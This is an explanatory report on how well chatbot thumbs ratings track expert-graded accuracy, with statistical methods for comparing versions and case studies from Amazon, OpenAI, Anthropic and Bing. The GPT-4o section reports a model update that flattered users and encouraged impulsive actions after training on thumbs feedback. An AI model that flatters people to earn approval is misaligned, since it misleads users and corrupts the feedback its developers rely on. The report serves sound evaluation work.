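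A developer could show users an old answer after a week or two and ask whether it turned out to be correct. The form should include "I don't know" so that people who never found out don't have to guess or skip the question. It should also ask about correctness instead of satisfaction with the outcome. Someone who got wet after a chatbot correctly reported a 20% chance of rain may be annoyed, but the answer wasn't wrong. Fewer people will respond after a delay, and those who suffered from an error may be especially keen to respond.

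No study described here has tested delayed thumbs ratings on a deployed chatbot. A developer could randomly assign users to rate an answer either immediately or two weeks later, then have experts grade the answers from both groups. If delay helps, users who rate later should give a thumbs-down to a larger share of the wrong answers, but not to a larger share of the correct ones.

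## Comparing rating shifts with accuracy shifts between versions

The positivity rate might fall when a new version of a chatbot makes more errors, even if users miss many of them. This depends on how often users rate correct and incorrect answers, and on whether the new version changes those habits.

### What moves the positivity rate

With accuracy still written as *a*, let *c₊* and *c₋* be the chances that a correct answer gets a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and *w₊* and *w₋* the same chances for a wrong answer. The formula for the positivity rate then becomes

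positivity rate = [*a c₊* + (1 − *a*) *w₊*] / [*a*(*c₊* + *c₋*) + (1 − *a*)(*w₊* + *w₋*)]

In the 100,000-answer example, the four chances are 2.0%, 0.4%, 1.5% and 1.5%. If they stay fixed, a small change in accuracy changes the positivity rate in proportion to

slope = (*c₊w₋* − *c₋w₊*) / (rating rate)²

which is 0.00024 / 0.0246², or about 0.4. A one-point fall in accuracy therefore lowers positivity by about 0.4 points. The slope is above zero only when *c₊w₋* is larger than *c₋w₊*, which is the same as saying that the odds ratio between ratings and grades is above 1. At an odds ratio of 1, positivity won't respond to accuracy, however many ratings the developer collects.

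Now suppose a new version is only 85% accurate. The table shows the ratings for 100,000 answers from each version in two cases. In the first, users' rating habits stay the same. In the second, users find the new version more pleasant, which raises both thumbs-up chances by a fifth.

| | Old version | New version, same habits | New version, more pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 85% | 85% |
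| **Liked and correct** | 1,800 | 1,700 | 2,040 |
| **Liked and wrong** | 150 | 225 | 270 |
| **Disliked and correct** | 360 | 340 | 340 |
| **Disliked and wrong** | 150 | 225 | 225 |
| **Positivity rate** | 79.3% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

If rating habits stay the same, positivity falls by 2.0 points. With the more pleasing version, it rises by 1.1 points, although 50% more answers are wrong. After rounding, that rise combines a 2.0-point fall from lower accuracy with a 3.0-point rise from changed habits. The split depends slightly on the order of calculation, and changing the habits first gives +2.8 and −1.8. A dashboard shows only the sum. In this example, a 12% rise in the chances of a thumbs-up would be enough to hide the whole loss of accuracy.

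Thumbs-downs are more useful here. They rise from 510 to 565 per 100,000 answers in both new versions, because the pleasant tone affected only thumbs-ups. A team should therefore track thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs separately, each as a share of all answers, though this won't help if a pleasant tone also makes users less likely to complain. To check rating habits directly, the team must have experts grade liked, disliked and unrated answers from both versions, then estimate the four chances for each version.

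The mix of questions also has to stay the same between versions. Suppose a chatbot is 90% accurate on both company policies and spreadsheet formulas, but its positivity rate is 60% on policies, which annoy people, and 85% on formulas. If policy questions grow from 20% to 40% of the ratings, overall positivity falls from 80% to 75% without any change in the chatbot. The team can correct for this by comparing versions within each topic and combining the results with fixed weights, provided it knows which topics affect ratings.

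Even if habits and questions hold steady, the team needs enough ratings to tell a real change from chance. The 2.0-point fall is about 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The team would need about 7,000 ratings per version, which means about 280,000 answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Experts could detect the same five-point loss of accuracy by grading about 680 answers from each version.

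### Before-and-after comparisons and random assignment

Comparing ratings from before and after a release requires no special set-up, but anything else that changed at the same time may explain the result. The chatbot that Zhao and colleagues studied at Amazon received 1,413 questions in February and 6,616 in March, after an update. They argue that users were effectively randomly assigned to a version because users didn't know which one they were using. This means users couldn't choose a version, but traffic more than quadrupled, so the users and their questions may well have differed between the two months.

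There were also only 58 ratings in February and 212 in March. Positivity fell from 17.2% to 14.6%, a relative change of −15%. Fieller's theorem, a standard method for ratios, gives a 95% interval of roughly −53% to +102%, so users' positivity toward the updated chatbot could have roughly halved or doubled.

Random assignment controls for outside causes, because both versions run at the same time for similar groups of people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used it to test models for its AI characters. Meta randomly assigned users to the current or the new model, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days. A chatbot whose users rate answers as often as those in the example would have to answer 2.8 million questions in that week to collect 7,000 ratings from each group.

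Assigning each user to one version is better than assigning each answer separately. A person who sees both versions in one conversation may judge the second by comparison with the first, and the second version's answers will also depend on the first version's.

Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar, but those who choose to rate may still differ between versions, because a friendlier version may persuade more people to rate. One of Nie and colleagues' measures has the same limitation, since it averages engagement only over users who engaged. Counting thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs per assigned user avoids this problem. A version's tone can also change how users rate, and random assignment doesn't prevent this because tone is part of what they receive. The more pleasing version in the table would get better ratings than the old one even in a perfectly run experiment.

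### Replaying the same questions

To measure the change in accuracy, a team can take a random sample of real questions, run each through both versions, and have experts grade the shuffled answers blind. Because both versions answer the same questions, an unusually hard sample can't give either version an advantage.

Suppose the experts grade 500 questions this way.

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
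|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 410 | 40 |
| **Old version wrong** | 15 | 35 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Only the 55 questions on which the versions differ contribute to the change, and its standard error is

√[40 + 15 − (40 − 15)² / 500] / 500

or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of 2.1 to 7.9 points for the fall. With separate samples of 500 questions for each version, the standard error would be 2.1 points, so replay gets the same precision from about half as many grades.

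Follow-up questions are harder to replay, because the user wrote them in response to the old version. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) cut each logged conversation at one of the user's messages, discarded the original reply and asked each candidate model to continue. They used a language model to pick the messages where a better reply could matter most. With 100 cases, this selection raised a score for how well their test predicted the results of live experiments on a Meta assistant from 32.4% to 66.3%. It gave no gain when they used all 5,000 available cases, because none were left out.

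Choosing messages that are likely to reveal a difference between versions helps a team detect one with less effort, but it would distort the accuracy estimate because it leaves out easy questions. An accuracy study should draw questions at random or weight them to correct for how they were chosen. It should also sample from users of both versions, since people may stop asking about things that the old version handled badly.

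Replaying old questions through a new version can't measure a shift in ratings, because no user sees the new answers. Zhao and colleagues replayed 1,412 questions through a later version of the Amazon chatbot and predicted that user satisfaction would rise by about 3 percentage points. They based this prediction on their model of past feedback and didn't collect new ratings or expert grades of accuracy. A full test needs replay to measure the change in accuracy and random assignment to measure the change in ratings.

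### Making a version worse on purpose

A typical release changes accuracy, tone, length and speed at once. If the share of positive ratings then stays flat, the team can't tell whether the ratings are insensitive to accuracy or another change offset the effect. A more informative test is to create a version that is less accurate by a known amount and see whether its ratings fall.

For *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008), Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims ran this kind of test on the search engine of a research paper archive. They built two series of search rankings, making each ranking worse than the one before it. In one series, they first removed information about which part of a document contained the search terms, then shuffled the top results. In the other, they swapped some of the top results with lower ones, then swapped more. They therefore knew the correct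 order of quality without asking anyone to judge it.

They then let real users search with each ranking and recorded eight measures of behaviour, such as how often people clicked, rewrote their search or gave up without clicking. With the traffic they had, none of the eight reliably put the rankings in the right order. Like the positivity rate, each measure describes one version at a time, and the analyst has to compare the averages.

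A different method, interleaving, did work. It merges the results of two rankings into a single list and counts which ranking's results get more clicks. Each user compares both rankings on the same search, so differences between users and questions largely cancel. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) later extended the evidence with data from commercial search engines. A chatbot could similarly show two answers side by side, but while a searcher can often see whether a paper is relevant, a chatbot user may prefer the better-written answer and never discover that it is wrong.

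To run a degradation test on a chatbot, a team could plant errors in some correct answers, as in the test of graders. This keeps the tone and length the same. Switching to a smaller model would also lower accuracy, but it might make the writing worse too, and users might react to that instead of the errors. Because the test gives people wrong answers, the team should use only harmless questions, recruit volunteers, and give them the correct answers afterwards.

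With the rating habits in the example, a deliberate drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% would lower positivity to 71.7%, and about 500 ratings per version would usually be enough to detect it. But detecting a drop this large wouldn't show that ratings can reveal the smaller losses likely between real releases. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the errors a chatbot makes by itself.

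The team should add a third version with the original facts in a friendlier or more confident style. If its ratings are more positive than the original's, style alone can move the ratings. Warren and colleagues' confidence labels had a similar effect on perceived accuracy, so this check could easily change the conclusion.

### Why a benchmark may move differently

Developers often already have benchmark scores for both versions, but these may be a poor substitute for expert grades. A benchmark score can rise while accuracy on users' questions falls, because the mix of questions is different. For example, if a new version improves from 95% to 97% on formulas but drops from 80% to 70% on company policies, its score will rise on a benchmark that only tests formulas, while its accuracy will fall for users who mostly ask about policies.

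| | Share of policy questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | 10% | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| **Users' questions** | 33% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

If positivity fell after this release, a team that trusted the benchmark would conclude that the ratings were wrong, even though accuracy had fallen too.

Reweighting the benchmark by topic would fix this example but not every mismatch. Benchmark questions are usually self-contained, while users leave out details, refer back to earlier messages and ask about documents that only their company has. Fixed tests also cover only the problems their designers thought of. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using them to catch known failures and using live monitoring to catch new failures and shifts in use.

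A score also becomes less reliable once developers train a model to do well on it. Nie and colleagues trained their character models against reward models, which predict which replies people will prefer. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live experiment, one measure of engagement was almost unchanged and the other fell by 2.9%. On a separate set of internal prompts, the reward model had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which the team could have taken as a warning. This experiment measured engagement rather than accuracy, but a developer who tunes a model to a public benchmark runs the same risk.

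Li and colleagues found a more complete reversal. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would come back within six hours, then used its scores to predict which models would do better in week-long experiments. In one batch, 22 comparisons were between models from different capability tiers, and the score predicted the wrong winner in all 22. This reversal could be detected only from live results. A formula that combined the score with other information, including the tier, got all 22 right.

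### Correlation across many versions

One pair of versions can't show whether ratings usually follow accuracy. A developer with many releases could plot each version's positivity rate against its accuracy, but few chatbots have enough versions for a convincing result.

With six versions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the 5% significance level. Even an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.99. If the true correlation were 0.6, a team would need about 20 versions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

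Random error in each point weakens the correlation, just as unreliable grades weaken phi. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, write the effect this way for a proxy metric, which is a quick measure that stands in for a slow or expensive one:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / true variance)

For example, suppose the true positivity rates of different versions have a standard deviation of 1 point and correlate with accuracy at 0.8. With 2,460 ratings per version, the random error in positivity is about 0.8 points, which lowers the expected observed correlation to 0.62. If accuracy has a true standard deviation of 2.5 points and the team estimates it from 500 expert grades per version, the error in those estimates lowers the correlation further, to about 0.55. With only six versions, a correlation of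 that size would probably not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

A high correlation can also be misleading, because accuracy and positivity may both rise over the years for separate reasons, such as better models and a growing base of loyal users. Correlating the changes between versions is safer than correlating the levels. But six versions give only five changes, which raises the threshold for statistical significance to 0.88, and neighbouring changes aren't independent. If version 3 gets unusually high ratings by chance, the measured change from version 2 will be too high and the change to version 4 too low.

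A related problem arises when a team compares several new versions, say five, with the same old one. If the old version's measured positivity is 1 point too low by chance, all five gains in positivity will look 1 point too large. This shared error moves every point on the plot by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the correlation between rating shifts and accuracy shifts. But it can make ratings appear to have improved for all five versions, and a team that counts how often ratings and accuracy moved in the same direction would then treat one chance error as five pieces of evidence.

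Li and colleagues had 489 comparisons, but these came from only 27 experiments and many shared a control group. To allow for this, they resampled whole experiments when estimating uncertainty. On the last 113 comparisons, their predictions scored 81.1% when they pooled all the comparisons and 63.0% when they counted each of the eight experiments equally. The pooled score gave more weight to a few large experiments where the method did well.

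### Error that ratings and grades share

If the ratings and the expert grades come from the same answers, chance can make positivity and accuracy correlate across versions that are equally good. Suppose a developer releases the same model many times under different names, and experts grade every rated answer. By chance, some releases will have more wrong answers among those that users rated, and these releases will also tend to get more thumbs-downs. Positivity and accuracy would then correlate across releases at about 0.27, the phi coefficient for single answers.

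Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the general formula:

observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the random errors

The second term shrinks only when each experiment gets larger, so adding more experiments doesn't remove it. Bibaut and colleagues, who worked on this problem at Netflix, estimate the second term from the variation between users within each experiment and subtract it. They also propose a version that pairs each user's result with the average result of the other users in the experiment, so that no user's random error is multiplied by itself. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead use a statistical model to separate true effects from noise, and they apply it to 307 experiments on a recommendation system.

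Subtracting the shared error can make it harder to choose between signals, for example to decide whether thumbs or copy events track accuracy better. Provenzano (2026) illustrates why in *The Noise Is the Signal* with two signals, A and B. Suppose their true covariances with the target are 1.0 and 0.8, and the shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. Without correction, the figures are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction reduces the gap to 0.2, but the random error from having few experiments stays just as large. The team would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank A and B as reliably as it could without the correction.

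In simulations modelled on 262 real experiments, Provenzano found that the uncorrected correlation ranked two candidate signals correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. This was because the signals most closely linked to the target among individual customers also tended to follow it across experiments. But a signal can also rise with the target among individuals and move against it across experiments. Provenzano reports that Bibaut and colleagues use clickbait as their motivating example. People who click more also buy more, but a change that adds clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. In that case, leaving the shared error in would favour the wrong signal.

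A chatbot developer with six versions can avoid the choice by randomly splitting users into two halves, using ratings from one half and having experts grade answers only from the other. The errors are then independent, so there is nothing to subtract. Provenzano used this kind of split to check the corrections. Splitting makes each estimate noisier, but since users rate so few answers and experts grade even fewer, the main drawback is losing half the ratings. Replay works well with this design because all its questions can come from the second half.

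### From versions back to single answers

Ratings and accuracy can correlate strongly across versions even if a thumbs-down is a poor sign of an error. Suppose users can't recognise errors, and press thumbs-down on 0.5% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones. If each new version is more accurate and also better written, and users give more thumbs-ups to better writing, ratings will rise with accuracy.

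| Version | Accuracy | Thumbs-up chance for any answer | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80% | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| **2** | 82% | 2.1% | 80.8% |
| **3** | 84% | 2.2% | 81.5% |
| **4** | 86% | 2.3% | 82.1% |
| **5** | 88% | 2.4% | 82.8% |

The correlation between ratings and accuracy across the five versions is above 0.99, but phi within each version is zero. Within a version, disliked answers are wrong exactly as often as liked ones, so reading the disliked ones would find no more errors than reading the same number of answers at random.

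The correlation also holds only while accuracy and writing improve together. If version 6 is even better written, with a 2.5% chance of a thumbs-up, but its accuracy drops back to 80%, positivity rises to 83.3% and the correlation across the six versions falls to 0.37. A team that had also measured phi would have had reason to distrust the correlation across the first five versions, because if ratings don't differ between correct and wrong answers within a version, something other than accuracy must be changing them between versions.

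## Model updates where ratings and quality could be compared

Few developers have published both user ratings and another measure of quality for the same update. The most detailed case comes from Amazon, and most of the others from explanations developers wrote after users complained.

### Amazon's company chatbot

Amazon's internal chatbot writes its answers from passages it finds in company documents. Between February and March 2025, its developers updated the model and added source articles on one group of questions, which Zhao and colleagues call Theme 1. Users rated 4.1% of answers in February and 3.2% in March.

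Software based on language models also scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six metrics from a framework introduced in *THELMA* (Patel, Mulkar and colleagues, 2025).

| Metric | What it measures | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source precision** | How much of the retrieved material the question needs | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| **Source query coverage** | How much of the question the retrieved material can answer | 0.71 | 0.48 |
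| **Response precision** | How much of the answer the question needs | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| **Response query coverage** | How much of the question the answer addresses | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| **Groundedness** | How many of the answer's claims the retrieved material supports | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| **Self-distinctness** | How little the answer repeats itself | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Five of the six averages fell, and so did the positivity rate. With so few ratings, the fall in positivity could easily be chance, so the two measures may not really agree.

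It's also unclear how much of the fall in the metrics came from the update. Zhao and colleagues used regression to estimate the update's effect on each metric, and the estimates still showed declines in groundedness, response precision and response query coverage. But they showed a rise of 0.283 in source precision, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.590, although its monthly average had dropped by 0.18.

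None of the six metrics measures accuracy. To score groundedness, the software splits an answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, an answer dates a clock tower to 1856 when the source gives 1896. Two of its seven claims contain the wrong date, so it scores 0.71. The score tests accuracy only if the sources are right, since an answer that repeats an outdated policy from its sources would score 1.

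The evidence that people agree with these scores is also limited. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the answer that human judges picked had the higher groundedness score in 96% to 100% of pairs. But the researchers had deliberately made one answer in each pair worse, and the judges were developers and scientists from teams that were adopting the framework. Zhao and colleagues report "reasonable alignment" with subject experts on the chatbot's own answers, but give no figure.

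### Predicting ratings from the six metrics

Zhao and colleagues used the six scores to model ratings for all users, not just the few who rated. They then subtracted the old version's average predicted rating from the new version's, a method known as a surrogate index.

They compared this with a direct estimate, which uses only the actual ratings and adjusts for characteristics such as how long the user had worked at the company.

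| Questions | Method | Estimated change | 95% interval | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theme 1** | Direct | −0.362 | −0.466 to −0.259 | 200 |
| **Theme 1** | Surrogate index | −0.029 | −0.056 to −0.002 | 1,264 |
| **All** | Direct | +0.164 | 0.041 to 0.286 | 134 |
| **All** | Surrogate index | −0.059 | −0.090 to −0.027 | 3,302 |

If the analysis coded a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the direct estimate for Theme 1 is a fall of 36 percentage points in positivity. The direct and surrogate estimates have the same sign for Theme 1, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for their method. The signs differ for all questions combined, and there they trust the surrogate estimate more because it isn't limited to answers that users chose to rate.

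The direct estimate for all questions is odd because it shows a 16-point rise, while raw positivity fell by 2.6 points. The mix of questions could explain this. Theme 1 seems to have supplied 200 of the 270 ratings. If 1,264 is the total number of Theme 1 questions, users rated about 16% of the answers in that theme and 1% of the rest. Zhao and colleagues based the estimate for all questions on a sub-sample stratified by theme, which may have given Theme 1 much less weight.

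The following split is invented, but it fits the published totals and the fall in Theme 1.

| Thumbs-ups / ratings | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| **Theme 1** | 9 / 20 (45%) | 15 / 180 (8%) |
| **Other themes** | 1 / 38 (3%) | 16 / 32 (50%) |
| **All** | 10 / 58 (17%) | 31 / 212 (15%) |

In a sub-sample of 134 ratings, with all 70 from the other themes and 64 from Theme 1, positivity would rise from about 9% to 23%. So the raw fall and the direct estimate could both be correct for the questions they represent. Chance and the adjustment for user characteristics could also have contributed to the difference between them.

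The surrogate estimates may be smaller than the direct ones for a reason unrelated to who rates. The method assumes that an update affects ratings only through the six metrics, which include neither speed nor tone. If those metrics only weakly affect ratings, the predicted change will be small. For example, if predicted positivity falls by 1.5 points for every 0.1 drop in the metrics, a 0.2 drop gives a predicted fall of 3 points, even if actual satisfaction fell by 30 points because the new version was slow or rude.

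Machine scores may also miss some of what annoys users. In Türkmen and Keleş's *Whom to Trust?* (2026), which covers 150,000 interactions with an online retailer's assistant, LLM graders broadly followed trends in user satisfaction but often missed nuances of dissatisfaction.

Self-selection also affects the surrogate index, because its model was trained on voluntary ratings. If those ratings had the same mix of themes as the 270, the model was trained mainly on reactions from people asking about Theme 1, then used to predict the reactions of people asking about everything else. If the model was trained on the same ratings used for the direct estimate, the two methods would also tend to agree on Theme 1, so their matching signs would be weak support for either.

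Because the update wasn't randomised, a change in users or questions could also have moved both the ratings and the metrics. A randomised test would need far more data than Amazon's 270 ratings, which could reveal only a very large change. Sun, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *BoRP*, describe a system at Alibaba that uses a language model's internal states to score satisfaction in every conversation. They calculate that detecting a 0.2% improvement would take about 235,000 users, or 225,000 after adjusting for each user's earlier scores.

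### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

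Thumbs ratings were used in both training and testing. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, but says the signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That can be true even if most thumbs-downs are for correct answers, because a correct answer can still go wrong in other ways, such as having an irritating tone.

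Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions. It usually judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which suggested people liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

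OpenAI finished the full release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and user feedback, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI has not said whether the positivity rate fell after the full release.

This case is mainly about flattery, and neither account reports whether the share of correct answers changed. A model that agrees too readily may confirm more false beliefs, but measuring that would have required OpenAI to grade answers from both versions. Its expert testers judged behaviour from informal conversations, so their doubts aren't expert grades of accuracy.

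The episode weakens two common reasons for trusting ratings. The first is that ratings agree with offline tests, but here both looked good and neither revealed the problem. The second is that random assignment makes a comparison of ratings fair. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on thumbs data, so people might like it more because it had learned what earns a thumbs-up. Developers who train on thumbs ratings therefore need a separate measure of quality.

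### Faults that users reported before tests found them

In other cases, users noticed a decline that developers' tests had missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints were also hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

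One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Ratings would have been a poor way to detect the bug in the early weeks. If every misdirected request got a wrong answer, accuracy in the 100,000-answer example would fall from 90% to 89.3%, and positivity would fall by only 0.3 points. Detecting that drop in positivity would take about 300,000 ratings from each period, which means more than 12 million answers.

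Tests can also miss a fault because they cover too little. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep its text short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints about this and two other changes, the company ran broader evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. It removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic credits users' detailed reports with helping it find the problems but gives no thumbs figures, so it's unclear whether the positivity rate would have revealed them too.

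Complaints can also make a decline look larger or more uniform than it is. OpenAI investigated its programming tool, Codex, after a growing number of people said in autumn 2025 that it had got worse. The main product metrics did not immediately show a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller faults rather than a single large one. Evaluations showed that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a model predicting whether users would return gave some support to that finding. A separate bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

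More people were using Codex, and more often, so the number of complaints could have risen even if quality had stayed the same. A developer should divide complaints by the number of answers or sessions, just as it divides thumbs-downs by all answers. Even then, publicity can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise ignore.

### Bugs as accidental experiments

A bug that affects only some users can let a developer test whether ratings track quality without giving anyone bad answers on purpose. When Anthropic's system sent some requests to the wrong servers, other people were using the same model normally. A developer in that position could compare thumbs-downs per answer between the two groups, then have experts grade a sample of answers from each.

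The developer would still need to check that the groups were otherwise alike. At Anthropic, once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. This would make any effect on those users easier to see, but the analysis should count users rather than messages, because messages from the same user are not independent.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an early example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug in a randomised experiment showed people very poor search results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results didn't help, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads were now more relevant than the search results.

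Microsoft was measuring its progress partly by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the broken version counted as an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues expected the gains to be temporary, since people would eventually move to a competitor. They recommended sessions per user as a key measure, because satisfied people come back more often. They also wanted fewer queries per session, as long as people were completing their tasks and not giving up.

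The Bing experiment assigned users at random, so it is good evidence that a measure of user activity can rise because a product has become worse. It didn't use thumbs ratings, though, and poor search results aren't the same as wrong answers. A chatbot developer could still mistake a rise in messages per user for success when people are asking again because the first answer was wrong.

### Cases where users and quality scores agreed

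Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* also provides some evidence of agreement. Cursor, a programming tool, has its own benchmark based on real coding sessions, and the benchmark's ranking of models by correctness is closer to the order suggested by user data than public benchmarks' rankings are. The company combines several measures of user interaction and output quality, but it does not say how much weight thumbs ratings have, if any, and gives no correlation coefficient in the text. Jain reports exceptions in which work looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the programmer using it.

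When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it reported results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, the new model's hallucination rate on these was 22.5% lower with web access and 9.6% lower without it. On a separate set of questions that OpenAI chose, in subjects such as medicine and law, the reductions were 26.8% and 19.7%.

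These figures don't measure whether ratings improved. Flagged conversations are also a biased sample, because they are included only if an earlier answer seemed wrong. If the old model gets a certain kind of question wrong half the time, and a developer reruns the questions it got wrong on the same model, about half the new answers will be right, although the model hasn't changed. A fair test compares the new model's answers with fresh answers from the old one, not with the answers that users flagged.

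### How often ratings and accuracy should disagree

None of these cases includes both a change in thumbs ratings and a change in expert-graded accuracy, so they can't be used to calculate the correlation. They do show that users can respond well to an update that makes the product worse. But a few such cases would be expected even if ratings usually rose and fell with accuracy.

Suppose that changes in positivity and accuracy follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of *ρ* across updates. The chance that they move in opposite directions is

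arccos(*ρ*) / π

With a correlation of 0.8, ratings and accuracy move in opposite directions in about 20% of updates, so a developer with 20 updates should expect about four reversals. The share rises to 33% with a correlation of 0.5 and 50% with no correlation.

The share of reversals among published cases is a poor guide to which of these is closest to the truth, because developers have much more reason to explain an update that upset users than to write about one in which ratings and accuracy both rose by a point. A developer could provide better evidence by publishing the changes in ratings and accuracy for every update over a year or two.

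## Regenerations, copies and follow-up corrections

Thumbs ratings are often too few to tell chatbot developers much about an update, so they also look at what users do without being asked. *Reading Between the Lines* covers nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google, where developers gave a thumbs rating to about 0.6% of turns, while a language model detected a pleased or annoyed tone in about 8%. Such signals are harder to interpret because people regenerate, copy and object for many reasons, only some of which involve a wrong answer.

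### Regenerations

A log of regenerations can record the prompt, the old and new answers, and the time of the request, but not the user's reason for regenerating, which an analyst has to guess from other clues.

| Why the user asked again | What this suggests about the first answer | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed a mistake** | It is wrong, if the user is right | The new answer changes a fact |
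| **Wanted to see if the chatbot would repeat itself** | The user had doubts | The user stops once two answers match |
| **Wanted more options, such as other slogans** | Nothing | Several regenerations of a creative request |
| **Disliked the length or tone** | Nothing about accuracy | The facts stay the same |
| **The answer stopped halfway or never loaded** | A technical failure | An error code or an unfinished answer |

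Technical failures are easy to remove if the log marks them. The other reasons for regenerating are harder to separate, and their mix depends on what people use the chatbot for. In the 100,000-answer example, suppose users regenerate 3% of the 10,000 wrong answers because they see the error, and another 1% of all answers because they want variety. That makes 1,300 regenerations, and 400 of them (31%) follow wrong answers.

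If accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, the regeneration rate would rise from 1.3% to 1.45%. If accuracy stayed the same but regenerations for variety doubled because people began using the chatbot to write slogans, the rate would rise to 2.3%. A developer who read the regeneration rate as an error rate would worry far more about the second change, although only the first made the chatbot less accurate.

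A regeneration gives the analyst a second answer to the same question, which a thumbs-down doesn't. If one answer gives the employee ten days of leave and the other gives five, at least one is wrong, whatever her reason for regenerating. A language model can search for such contradictions, and experts can then grade both answers. This method won't find an error that the chatbot repeats in both answers.

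No published study appears to have compared regenerations with expert grades of the answers. *Reading Between the Lines* only suggests that researchers could investigate high regeneration rates as a possible sign that users are struggling. In the older Bing case, people searched more when a bug made the results worse, but that involved search results and new queries rather than chatbot answers and regenerations. A company that logs regenerations could easily run a direct test. Experts would grade random samples of regenerated and other answers, separately for creative and factual requests, without knowing which answers users had regenerated.

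### Copies

A product can log clicks on a copy button, text that users select and copy, or both. If it logs only the button, it misses the employee who highlights "ten days" and uses a keyboard shortcut. The log also doesn't normally show where the text was pasted. She might paste it into an email to her manager, which suggests that she accepts it, but she might also paste it into a search engine to check it, or send it to a colleague and ask whether it can be right.

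Whether people copy a response depends heavily on the task. Someone who asks for 350°F in Celsius can just read the answer and set the oven, while someone who asks for a cover letter needs the text. These differences between tasks can make copying look like a sign of accuracy when it isn't one. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 email drafts, of which 98% are free of errors, and answers 1,000 policy questions with 80% accuracy. Users copy half the drafts and 5% of the policy answers, regardless of whether they are right.

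| | Copied | Wrong among copied | Not copied | Wrong among not copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email drafts** | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| **Policy answers** | 50 | 10 | 950 | 190 |
| **Total** | 550 | 20 (3.6%) | 1,450 | 200 (13.8%) |

Copied answers have about a quarter of the error rate of uncopied answers, but within each task, copying is unrelated to accuracy. An analyst should therefore compare copied and uncopied answers to the same kind of request.

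People also tend to copy an answer before trying it, so the copy reflects only what they noticed while reading. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse tracking to record how 59 paid online workers read chatbot answers. On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and some barely read it. People may therefore copy an error in the last paragraph of a long answer into a document without noticing it.

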